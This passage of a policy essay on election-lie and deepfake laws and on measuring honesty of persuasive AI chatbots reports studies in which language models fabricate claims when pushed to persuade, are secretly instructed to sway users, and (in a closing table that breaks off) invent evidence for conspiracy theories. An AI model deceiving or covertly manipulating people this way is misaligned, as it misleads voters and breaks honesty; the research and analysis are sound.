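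The ruling keeps judges out of policy arguments, but it also means that whether the law covers a claim depends little on how easily someone can prove it false. Checking whether Watkins had moved to the constituency only required finding out where he lived, while deciding whether he had "courted" extremists required much more interpretation. South Australia's test would probably have covered the first claim more easily than the second.

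A later case arose from the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, during which Boris Johnson repeatedly said that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week, a figure that ignored Britain's rebate. Section 106 did not apply because the claim was not about a candidate, so Marcus Ball, a campaigner, tried to prosecute Johnson privately for misconduct in public office. This old common-law offence is meant for officials who seriously abuse the public's trust, and it carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

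A magistrates' court summoned Johnson in May 2019, but the High Court quashed the summons the following month in *Johnson v Westminster Magistrates' Court*. It held that the offence concerns how people carry out their official duties. Johnson held public office when he made the claim, but he made it while campaigning, which was not one of his official duties. The judges also noted, as Barajas-Servin recounts, that Parliament had twice chosen not to pass a general law against false campaign statements.

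That is a much narrower reason than the American courts gave. The British judges refused to create a broad ban themselves by extending an offence that carries a possible life sentence, but they did not rule out Parliament passing such a ban.

A broader British ban would still have to comply with Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are clear in law and necessary in a democratic society. Pentney and Shattock, in *Electoral Disinformation under the ECHR*, criticise the European Court of Human Rights for treating election falsehoods as a matter of individual rights and neglecting the electorate's interest in being informed. They wrote while the court was considering *Bradshaw v United Kingdom*, in which three politicians complained that the British government had not properly investigated Russian interference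 in elections. The court ruled for the government in July 2025. European law therefore seems to leave governments considerable freedom in responding to election disinformation, although the case did not concern a ban on lies.

### The Welsh duty

Wales is now using that freedom in an unusual way. Since 27 June 2026, section 24 of the *Senedd Cymru (Member Accountability and Elections) Act 2026* has required ministers to ban false or misleading statements of fact in Senedd elections. The ban will exist only once ministers write it into a Conduct Order, the secondary legislation that sets the detailed rules for Senedd elections, and the Senedd approves that order.

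The Senedd Standards of Conduct Committee's *Individual Member Accountability* (2025) examined deliberate deception by politicians, and the government introduced its bill that November. The Welsh Government's *Senedd Cymru (Member Accountability and Elections) Act Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the Act imposes a duty, not merely a power, because the bill was passing at the end of the Senedd's term and a duty would ensure that the next government included a ban in a future order.

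The Act gives ministers a wide range of choices. They can define a statement of fact, decide whether to cover misleading statements or only false ones, and choose the period, subjects, speakers and standard of fault. They can also add exceptions and create criminal offences. An order that forbade candidates to knowingly give a false polling date in the last month of a campaign would seem to satisfy the Act. So would an order that forbade anybody to publish a misleading statement on any subject, even by mistake, though it would be far harder to defend under Article 10.

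The bill's critics objected to this range. The Senedd's Legislation, Justice and Constitution Committee said that ministers should not create a criminal offence through secondary legislation, and the committee that scrutinised the bill called the approach inappropriate. Members can amend a bill line by line, but they normally have to accept or reject an order as a whole. Sarah Nason, a legal academic, warned of the constitutional and human rights risks of leaving the definition to ministers. Ministers also belong to parties that will be fighting the election. The Senedd's vote on an order is some protection against a self-serving definition, and a court could quash an order that breached the Convention.

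Barajas-Servin takes the duty as settled and asks what ministers should do with it. He would avoid a single general offence and start with three kinds of falsehood that an adjudicator can identify without having to judge political truth:

- False information about how to vote, such as a wrong polling date, which anybody can check against the official record.
- Demonstrably false factual claims in campaign material that the campaign controls.
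- Synthetic impersonation, where the question is whether the candidate really said or did what a recording shows.

He would leave out claims about a manifesto's economic effects, because they depend on contested assumptions. He would also leave out broken promises, because people can rarely prove that a promise was false when it was made. The Act allows such an order, since ministers may limit the ban to particular subjects and speakers.

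The first category has the most support elsewhere. Even the US Supreme Court has suggested that it would accept such bans, and Horder, who writes on criminal law and elections, treats falsely telling people that they cannot vote as a separate kind of fraud. The second category is much less secure, because it is close to section 113 and would bring most of the same disputes. It would clearly cover Labor's misquotation of Leanne Castley, but it is unclear whether the Liberals' $302 forecast would count as "demonstrably false". Ministers could reduce the problem by limiting this category at first to misquotations and to figures that contradict a published official source, but the ban would then miss many inventions, such as an alleged secret plan that nobody has written down.

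There is no sign yet of a draft order. Barajas-Servin knew of none in mid-September. On 1 November, Marshall (2026) reported in *New Senedd recall provisions come into force* on the latest step under the Act, which concerned the recall of Senedd members between elections. Ministers have until the 2030 election, but they may struggle to win the vote. Plaid Cymru, which pressed for the ban and now governs, holds 43 of the 96 seats. Reform UK, which supplied the only vote against the bill, holds 34, so Plaid will need support or abstentions from the smaller parties.

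## Fabricated recordings and the narrower question of authenticity

In October 2026 the People's Party, Spain's main opposition party, posted a deepfake video in which people linked to the governing Socialists appeared to admit to acts such as taking kickbacks (Bot Mutiny, *Spain PP Deepfake Ad Draws Legal Complaint*, 2026, summarising a Guardian report). A fake version of former prime minister José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero talked about hiding jewellery in a safe, an allusion to an investigation in which the real Zapatero denies wrongdoing. The only disclosure that the video was made with AI was a note in tiny, nearly transparent type. Within days the video had almost two million views, and one of the people depicted had filed a legal complaint.

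A judge can usually decide whether a recording is authentic without deciding whether what it alleges is true. Investigators may need years to establish whether Zapatero hid any jewellery, but it is much easier to establish whether he made this confession, because the party concedes in its own label that he did not.

That is probably the main reason legislators responding to AI have mostly regulated authenticity. New South Wales banned election deepfakes in March 2026, but lying in a political ad was still legal there six months later, as The New Daily pointed out. In the United States, 26 states have laws on political deepfakes (Roth and Gotsis, 2026, *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW*), while courts have struck down several bans on election lies. Self-interest may also play a part, since any politician could be the victim of a fake video, whereas a ban on false claims also limits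 what a politician's own party can say.

### Four invented ads

The distinction is easiest to see with ads that differ in only one or two respects. Suppose that South Australia's present laws had been in force during the 2022 campaign, when Steven Marshall was premier, and that a rival party had used AI to make these ads about ambulance ramping:

| Ad | Did Marshall say or do it? | Is the claim true? | Deepfake ban | Section 113 |
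|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic video of Marshall saying "Ambulances spent 1,522 hours ramped in February" | No | Yes | Breach | Possible breach |
| Realistic video of Marshall saying "Ramping is worse than ever" | No | No | Breach | Breach |
| Video of Marshall waltzing between queued ambulances, clearly labelled as AI satire | No | It makes no factual claim | Breach | Probably no breach |
| AI-written leaflet saying "Ramping is worse than ever" | The leaflet doesn't quote him | No | No breach | Breach |

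The fabricated video may breach section 113 even though its figure is correct, because a recording also makes an implied statement of fact, that the person in it said those words. Authenticity is therefore a narrow part of truth, and the older law may already cover it. Canberra's similar law covered Labor's misquotation of Leanne Castley in 2024, and a fabricated recording of her would also have been a misquotation.

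The ACT Electoral Commission is more pessimistic, saying it would have had no recourse if anyone had raised concerns about AI in the 2024 election, according to the Canberra news site Region (2025). That seems right for an ad the Canberra Liberals ran that year. Cyber Daily says it showed an AI depiction of Andrew Barr, the chief minister, beside news headlines about hospital waiting times and housing, and a viewer might well have learned nothing false from it. The commission's view seems wrong for a fake confession, though a separate deepfake ban would make that case quicker to decide because the commissioner would not have to consider whether the fake misled anyone to a material extent.

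A ban on fakes is hardest to defend when it covers satirical videos. Roth and Gotsis report on a study of 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 American presidential election, which found that about 78 percent were not meant to deceive and relied instead on humour, flattery or association. The sample is small and comes from a database whose curators choose incidents they consider significant, so the true share could be quite different. But if most political deepfakes are like this, a ban without an exception for satire will mainly cover videos that are not meant to deceive.

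### Consent rules in Australia

South Australia has no such exception. An Act it passed in 2024 forbids anyone to distribute an AI-generated electoral advertisement that depicts a real person doing something they did not do. The ban took effect in time for the March 2026 state election, as the South Australian Attorney-General's Department (2025) announced on 13 October. The main defence is the written consent of everyone depicted. A label is required even with consent and does not substitute for it. A video must state that it is artificially generated, both aloud for at least three seconds and in legible text on screen throughout.

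The maximum fine is $5,000 for an individual and $10,000 for a body corporate. Oddly, a party could be fined more under section 113 for a misleading sentence than for fabricating a rival's confession, although a deceptive fake could breach both provisions. The commissioner has the same powers to seek a withdrawal and a correction under both.

The definition also leaves a gap. It covers content "generated wholly by artificial intelligence" or altered with technology that the regulations prescribe. When the Electoral Commission of South Australia briefed candidates in January 2026, it mentioned only wholly generated content. If the regulations prescribe nothing, a party could arguably use AI to replace one sentence in a genuine speech and stay outside the ban. The altered speech would probably deceive more people than a wholly synthetic video.

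New South Wales avoided this problem by covering material that AI has "substantially" generated or "significantly" altered. Its ban applies only during the election period, but breaking it carries up to six months in prison. A separate offence covers invented people, events and places that a reasonable person would think were real, unless the material is labelled.

The state's opposition proposed a defence of substantial truth or fair comment, which the government sensibly rejected. With a truth defence, a court judging a video like the Spanish one would have to decide whether Zapatero had hidden the jewellery, and avoiding such questions is the main advantage of an authenticity rule. A satire defence would not have this drawback. The government said its bill already protected satire, but the bill expressly exempts only cartoons and animated drawings. The federal bill that lapsed in 2025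 did exempt satire, and covered only depictions of candidates that were inaccurate and misleading to a material extent.

The deepfake bans' lack of an exemption for clearly labelled satire could matter under the implied freedom's necessity test, because a ban with that exemption would restrict speech less and probably protect voters just as well. The bans look more vulnerable than section 113 on this point, although South Australia's ban covers only advertisements and so probably doesn't apply to a comedian's sketch.

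Tasmania's rule is older and much broader. Section 196 of its Electoral Act 2004 forbids using a candidate's name, photograph or likeness during the election period without the candidate's written consent. The ACT Legislative Assembly's June 2026 inquiry report records the ACT Greens' view that this makes Tasmania "almost uniquely immune" to election deepfakes. The committee called the Tasmanian law imperfect but a useful starting point, and recommended that the government consider a similar one. The ACT's attorney-general had already said she was open to the idea.

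The Tasmanian approach also restricts accurate material. Labor would have needed Castley's consent to quote her correctly, and she would have had no reason to give it. A leaflet that named a rival and truthfully reported how they had voted would also need the rival's consent. If Canberra's government follows the recommendation, it would do better to cover fabricated likenesses but not names or genuine photographs.

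### Anonymous makers and enforcement

Yee-Fui Ng raised a more practical objection before the same committee. She said that people who make malicious deepfakes are hard to trace and will not bother to ask for consent.

She is right about anonymous fakes, but parties have published many recent ones under their own names. The Point's *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026) lists several from Victoria's 2026 campaign, including a Liberal series based on rumours that the premier, Ben Carroll, naps during the working day. Labor answered with a Halloween ad in which the Liberal leader appeared to threaten to "Americanise" health care. A commissioner could easily identify the people responsible for either.

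Acting against the platform is more useful when the material is anonymous. In Singapore the official who runs the election can order a social media service to remove a banned deepfake, and a service that refuses faces a fine of up to a million dollars. South Australia's commissioner can send a request only to someone who distributed the ad or caused or permitted its distribution, and it is unclear whether that includes a platform.

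Even an ordinary Facebook page can be hard to attribute. In July 2026 an Adelaide activist asked the state's commission to investigate a page that supported the government's sporting developments. InDaily's *Formal investigation call into Facebook page trolling park lands protesters* (2026) reports that Reggie Martin, Labor's former state secretary, was listed as the page's authoriser until June. The party and the government denied running it.

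The commission told InDaily that it does not comment on investigations or complaints, so its new ban is hard to assess. No deepfake ruling from the March election seems to have become public. The ban may have deterred parties, nobody may have complained, or the commission may have settled complaints privately.

In 2023, South Korea's parliament banned realistic election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labelled. The National Election Commission reported finding 129 violations between 29 January and 16 February 2024, the first weeks of the ban, and 388 by that April's general election. So officials can find these videos in large numbers. But the totals are of posts rather than convictions, and because the ban includes labelled fakes, they do not show how many posts could have deceived a voter.

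### The challenges in California and Minnesota

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris in which an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video parody. Spoto (2025) reports in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice this way "should be illegal". In September Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day.

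One of them, AB 2839, applied to people who distributed deceptive election material. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* explains that the person had to act knowingly and with malice, and that the ban began 120 days before an election. Anyone who received the material could sue. Satire was lawful only with a disclaimer.

California argued that the law regulated only content that falsely appeared to be an authentic record of events, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (2025), an American privacy group, supported its defence. Judge John Mendez struck the law down in August 2025. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But he treated the distinction between authentic and fabricated records as another way of sorting speech by whether it is true, so the law had to pass strict scrutiny, as a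 ban on false statements would.

California's law failed in court partly because it punished fakes that might harm a candidate but not flattering ones, which the judge considered discrimination by viewpoint. It also went further than defamation or fraud law, because it didn't require proof that a fake had injured anyone. The state could also have relied on counterspeech and fact-checking instead.

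The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, adds in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that the state could not say whether his video broke the law. The judge counted this as evidence that the law was too vague. He also found that compulsory disclaimers would "kill the joke". The group says the required label was too large to fit on Kohls's videos.

A legislature could correct some of these faults by treating flattering and damaging fakes alike, letting only the person depicted sue, and exempting obvious satire without requiring a label. The objection about counterspeech would remain, and some evidence supports it. Roth and Gotsis cite a 2025 experiment in which journalists' fact checks greatly reduced, and sometimes eliminated, the damage that toxic deepfakes did to a politician's reputation. However, a candidate can't make sure that people see the fact check, as an experimenter can.

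California's other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deceptive election content. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Mendez found it in conflict with Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and the challengers filed their answer in March 2026. The arguments Kohls's lawyers describe from that answer all concern AB 2655. Section 230 would probably give less protection to a company whose own chatbot made a false statement, because it covers content that somebody else created.

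Minnesota bans political deepfakes for a period before an election, while most other states with deepfake election laws only require a disclosure. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged the ban in September 2024. A federal judge refused to suspend it in January 2025, and an appeals court later agreed. The law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, so Kohls's labelled parodies did not put him at risk. Franson had waited too long to sue. Neither court ruled on whether the ban violates the First Amendment. X Corp., which owns the social network X, brought its own case in April 2025, and it was still undecided a year later.

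### Falsehoods that impersonate nobody

An authenticity rule protects recordings as evidence that voters have good reason to trust, since a recording of a confession is usually more convincing than a rival's accusation. It also protects the person depicted, who can complain without disproving an allegation. But a party can still use AI to mislead voters without faking anyone's words.

In October 2026 Tasmania's premier wrongly claimed that a school was removing all references to Christmas from its end-of-year celebrations. According to The Point, Eric Abetz, one of his ministers, then published an AI video of a sad child who had practised the part of a shepherd before the school cancelled the nativity play. Because the child was invented, Abetz needed nobody's consent. New South Wales's labelling offence might cover such a video during an election, but a label would disclose only that the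 child was artificial and would not correct the false story about the school.

Consent rules also do not stop candidates from faking their own likenesses, because a candidate can always consent to the use of her own. Williams (2026), in *Right-wing candidate used fake AI portraits in council campaign*, reports that detection software rated a Melbourne candidate's campaign portraits as very likely to be AI-generated or AI-edited.

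A ban on fakes also does not cover someone who dismisses a genuine recording as a deepfake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit politicians gain from such denials the "liar's dividend". It grows as voters learn how good fakes have become. A truth-in-political-advertising law could cover the denial if the politician made it in an ad.

Most chatbot conversations also fall outside authenticity rules. A chatbot that tells a voter in its own voice that the government will close the local hospital is not impersonating anyone. The rules can apply only when a chatbot poses as a real person. Roth and Gotsis mention a British MP who had himself turned into a chatbot, and someone could build one of a rival without the rival's consent. If that chatbot invented a policy in the rival's name, its answer would be both inauthentic and false. South Australia's deepfake ban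 would still not cover a typed answer, because it applies only to images and sound.

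## What an honesty rule for persuasive AI would measure

Authenticity rules do not cover a chatbot that speaks in its own voice, so a rule for it has to address whether its claims are true. Section 113 does that for advertisements. But a chatbot conversation is private and usually contains far more factual claims than a poster or television spot, and the system can adapt its arguments to the voter as it goes.

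Of these differences, the number of claims seems to matter much more than tailoring. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o persuaded people 41 percent more than a 200-word message by the same model, and that the gain was 52 percent with GPT-4.5. Giving the models personal information about each participant added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring nor interaction was clearly better than a generic message, but its studies were smaller.

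### More claims, more persuasion

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a political statement. Most then discussed the statement with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The models used eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. The most effective was supplying facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

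The researchers used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the claims. It rated 81 percent of them accurate, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was told to rely on facts, compared with 78 percent under the other strategies. David Rand, a senior author, explained in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that models start making claims up when they run out of accurate evidence.

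Lying did not in itself seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but did not persuade people any better. A persuader that had to drop its false claims might therefore remain almost as persuasive, provided it had enough true ones to replace them.

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in late summer 2024. People who favoured the other candidate moved roughly two to four points out of 100 toward the chatbot's candidate. The effect was weaker a month later but still detectable. Similar conversations before the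 2025 elections moved 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles by about 10 points.

In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Even a neutral rule would therefore produce more findings against one side. That side would probably blame the fact-checkers, so a regulator would need to publish enough of the checked claims for outsiders to test the accusation.

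*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. They included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for cash prizes. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and in a separate test it raised about three times as much for charity as canvassers did.

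The AI lost its advantage over the debaters when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, which cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. An accuracy rule would therefore leave most of the AI's advantage in place. A limit on the length or speed of replies might remove it but would also restrict true speech.

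The participants' sense that a partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false. Complaints and user ratings would therefore miss most false claims.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

In survey experiments with 19,145 participants, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than standard campaign ads (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). These experiments paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot, so the results may overstate its influence in daily life. A campaign can show its ad to people who never asked about politics, while a chatbot can usually persuade only people who ask it a suitable question.

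In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's assistants to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other people used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

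| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change was too small to distinguish from zero. Four in ten people with the persuasive assistant never saw it mention basic income, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to create openings. When the assistant did raise the policy, it was usually brief. The covert instruction also led users to find the assistant slightly more biased and made them less willing to keep using it.

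The result is reassuring about one kind of manipulation. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a company also trained its model to be persuasive, which the researchers did not do. They also studied only one policy, though they chose it because opinions on it should be easy to change.

The experiment reveals a gap in an honesty rule that measures only accuracy. An assistant can argue for or against a basic income without making a false claim, so a company could secretly make its assistant favor one side and still get a perfect accuracy score. Detecting that would take a different measure, such as whether the assistant's answers to the same questions become more one-sided.

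### Telling a model to be accurate

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of an accuracy rule. The researchers asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. About nine in ten of these theories were rated false when fact-checked. The researchers gave GPT-4o no special instruction about accuracy in one study, then told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the next.

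| | No accuracy instruction | Accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| False claims when arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Rise in belief when arguing for it | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| False claims when arguing against it | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Fall in belief when arguing against it | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |

The instruction greatly weakened the case for the conspiracy theories but had little effect on the case against them. The difference is large, although the two studies recruited their participants separately, which makes the comparison less reliable than one from a single randomised experiment.

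Part of the improvement came from the model failing to promote a theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was told to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out accurate information. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 percent of its earlier effect. It could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context, much as a campaign chatbot could with true figures on ambulance ramping.

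An accuracy rule would probably limit persuasion less in an ordinary election than on the subject of conspiracy theories. Most conspiracy theories are false, so a model that has to be accurate will soon run short of arguments for them, but both sides of a dispute about hospital funding can usually find plenty of true claims to support their position.

There is some evidence that truth helps a persuader. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models that disagreed with a participant won them over 81 percent of the time when arguing for the truth and 71 percent when arguing against it. But that result came from an exploratory analysis, and the tests planned in advance found little evidence of such an advantage, so a campaign can't count on accuracy to persuade people.

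The GPT-4o results also suggest a way to measure something closer to honesty. The model made far fewer false claims when instructed to be accurate, so ignorance cannot explain most of the earlier ones. An examiner could ask a campaign's chatbot the same questions twice, once with the campaign's instructions and once with an instruction to be accurate. If 23 percent of its claims were false the first time and 6 percent the second, the system could have avoided most of the falsehoods. This would be good evidence of negligence, without requiring anyone to read the model's beliefs.

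### Whether a chatbot's reply is an advertisement

South Australia's Electoral Act does not define "advertisement", so advertisers have been able to dispute whether the word covers social media posts. They would have a better argument that it does not cover conversations with a chatbot. Hill and colleagues think an advertisement has to be a public notice. If so, a private exchange in which a voter asks the questions is more like an interview, which the Act does not cover.

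Suppose a party sends the same text message to 50,000 voters, inviting them to ask about hospitals, and an AI system answers anyone who replies. The invitation is an advertisement, like a leaflet, but by its fifth reply to a voter, the system is writing text that only that voter will read. A court could treat the whole service as one advertisement, because the party built it to win votes and offered it to the public. The court could also decide that only the invitation was an advertisement, and then the party could keep the invitation accurate while the chatbot made false claims.

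A general-purpose assistant's answers are further from the ordinary meaning of "advertisement". If the assistant invents a figure about ambulance ramping and its company has no interest in the election, the answer is probably not "calculated to affect the result" either. Velez and colleagues mention a case from May 2025 that involved no advertisement, whatever its cause. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

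Stretching the word "advertisement" to cover all of this would be a mistake, because if every answer that might influence a voter counted as one, so would interviews and private emails, which parliament left out. A separate rule based on what the system is for would be better. One part could cover any system that a party, company or campaign group deploys to persuade people about an election, whether by text message, on a website or inside another app, and whether or not anyone else sees the reply.

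The second part, for general-purpose assistants, should be narrower. It could cover answers about how to vote and about checkable political facts, such as a candidate's voting record, and leave out other conversations. It should also cover an assistant whose operator secretly instructs it to favour one side. Otherwise a company could avoid the stricter rule for campaign chatbots by calling its system an assistant.

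Even under the narrow version, an examiner would have to choose carefully which conversations to examine. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with its Claude models in late September 2026, and Velez and colleagues report that about 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about five on those subjects. The examiner would therefore have to pick out the political conversations first and check how many had been missed.

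### One statement or an error rate

Section 113 applies to one statement at a time, which suits an ad that shows everyone the same claim. A hypothetical campaign chatbot might hold 200,000 conversations, each with 20 checkable claims. If 5 percent of those claims were false, the chatbot would make 200,000 false claims, an average of one per conversation. South Australia's commission struggled with 117 allegations about misleading ads in 2022, so it could not rule on every false claim the chatbot made.

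It could estimate the error rate much more easily. Suppose an examiner checks 1,000 claims drawn at random from the 4 million and finds that 5 percent are false. The margin of error, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0135, or about 1.4 percentage points.

The true rate is therefore probably between 3.6 and 6.4 percent. The total number of claims hardly affects this margin, so a chatbot with ten times as many conversations would not need a larger sample.

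The claims should come from 1,000 different conversations. If the examiner checks all 20 claims in each of 50 conversations, the sample is less informative, because a chatbot that starts inventing figures in a conversation may well continue. If m is the number of claims checked per conversation and ρ is the correlation in accuracy between claims from the same conversation, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). When m is 20 and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1.7 and the margin rises to 2.3 points.

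Mistakes by the fact-checker are harder to deal with, because a larger sample does not reduce them. Suppose an automated checker misses 20 percent of false claims and wrongly rejects 3 percent of true ones. If 5 percent of all claims were false, it would reject 6.9 percent. An examiner who knows the checker's error rates, from comparing it with careful human judgements, can recover the true rate with a simple calculation. But about 42 percent of the rejected claims would be true, so the checker would be unfit to decide whether any particular claim deserved a penalty.

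The error rate is also open to manipulation. Here are three hypothetical chatbots, each with 200,000 conversations:

| Chatbot | Checkable claims per conversation | Share false | False claims per conversation | Total false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 5% | 1 | 200,000 |
| Same, padded with 20 trivial truths | 40 | 2.5% | 1 | 200,000 |
| Brief | 5 | 8% | 0.4 | 80,000 |

Padding halves the error rate without removing any falsehoods, and it might make the chatbot more persuasive. The brief chatbot has the highest error rate but tells voters the fewest falsehoods. In the 2025 experiments, the models averaged about 6 claims per conversation, of which 16 percent were inaccurate. In their most persuasive conversations, they made about 22 claims, of which 30 percent were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims less than doubled, but the number of inaccurate claims per conversation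 rose about sevenfold. A rule should therefore measure both the error rate and the number of false claims per conversation, and ignore claims too trivial to matter.

### What an average hides

An average gives the same weight to a slightly inflated budget figure and a wrong polling date. Suppose one in every 10,000 of the original chatbot's claims gives the wrong polling date. That makes 400 claims, enough to decide a close seat if the voters who heard them stayed at home. A random sample of 1,000 claims would have about a 10 percent chance of containing one. The examiner would need to sample about 30,000 claims to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

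The examiner could instead look for these errors directly by asking the chatbot about the polling date thousands of times in different words and searching its records for dates. Serious errors like these should also get individual rulings, like those under section 113, because a single one can make somebody miss the vote. A made-up claim that a candidate committed a crime should get an individual ruling too.

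An average can also hide who hears the false claims. If a chatbot talks to equal numbers of people who know a lot about politics and people who know little, an overall rate of 5 percent might mean 2 percent with the first group and 8 percent with the second. Evans and colleagues worried about this kind of system. An examiner could pose as different voters and compare the rates, and should also compare conversations about different parties, given the uneven results that Lin and colleagues found.

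True statements can add up to a false impression, and neither checking a single claim nor measuring the error rate would reveal it. Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. When GPT-4o had no accuracy instruction, even these conversations raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation.

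An examiner could ask readers of whole conversations whether the chatbot left out something important, but supporters of different parties would often disagree. Where possible, it would be better to measure what people believe afterwards. Volunteers could talk to the chatbot about ambulance ramping and then say whether ramping had risen or fallen since the last election. If they were wrong more often than people who had talked to a neutral assistant, the conversation had misled them, even if each sentence in it was accurate. This method only works for questions with known answers, and it costs much more than checking claims.

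The error rate is therefore the best basis for routine enforcement, as long as the examiner also counts false claims per conversation. A regulator could use the standard of negligent falsehood to set the threshold, by comparing the chatbot with other systems that do similar work. A company would then face a penalty for an unusually high error rate, not for a single mistake among four million claims. Tests of what people come to believe are too expensive to run on every system, but a regulator could use them on the largest ones.

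### What the EU's rules require

The European Union's laws on AI and political advertising contain little of this and mainly require disclosure. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act (2024), a company must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it. The article also requires disclosure for AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A company can meet the first duty by having its chatbot tell voters that it is an AI, even if the chatbot then gives them a false account of a party's policy.

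Two other parts of the Act come closer. Article 5 bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, which would be hard to prove for a false claim about a hospital budget. The Act also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as "high-risk". Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, the makers of these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it. An error-rate rule could build on that requirement, but the Act does not define accuracy for a chatbot that argues about politics. A general-purpose assistant is also unlikely to count as high-risk on this basis, because its maker does not intend it to influence votes.

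The EU's 2024 regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising seems to define an advertisement more broadly than South Australia's Act does. It covers a message spread "by any means", including through a party's in-house work, if the message comes from a political actor or is designed to influence a vote. A party's chatbot would probably fall within that definition, and the party would then have to label it as political advertising and disclose who paid for it. The regulation also restricts the use of personal data to target voters, but it does not require the message to be true.

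A disclosure rule is easier to enforce than a truth rule, because an official can see whether a label is present. The evidence on whether disclosure protects voters is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. A warning about bias seems to work better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT talked to 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic question differed from the consensus among economists. It persuaded them less if they had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party.

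That result supports telling voters who is behind a chatbot and which side it is on. But the researchers had told ChatGPT to stay truthful, so the warning made people less receptive to information that was meant to be accurate. A voter who distrusts everything a labelled chatbot says may avoid some false beliefs but also reject useful corrections. Disclosure cannot replace a rule about accuracy because it doesn't help voters tell true claims from false ones.

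### What AI companies promise

The standards that AI companies publish for their own models are stricter about honesty than either European law. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, prohibits them by default from misleading users, including by creating false impressions through selective facts. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar rule and also covers misleading statements that are technically true. As written, both would cover the ramping chatbot that section 113 would miss.

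Anthropic's rule applies only to sincere assertions, so Claude is not lying when it argues one side or writes a persuasive essay at a user's request. This makes sense for a student preparing for a debate, who knows the case is one-sided because they asked for it. The exception works poorly for campaign chatbots, because the campaign chooses the side and the voter may take the answers as sincere. A legal rule should therefore depend on what the voter has reason to expect, regardless of who wrote the instructions.

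A published standard is also no guarantee of how a model will behave. In their last study, Costello and colleagues told four models to argue for conspiracy theories and gave them permission to invent evidence:

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | False claims when told to promote it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% |
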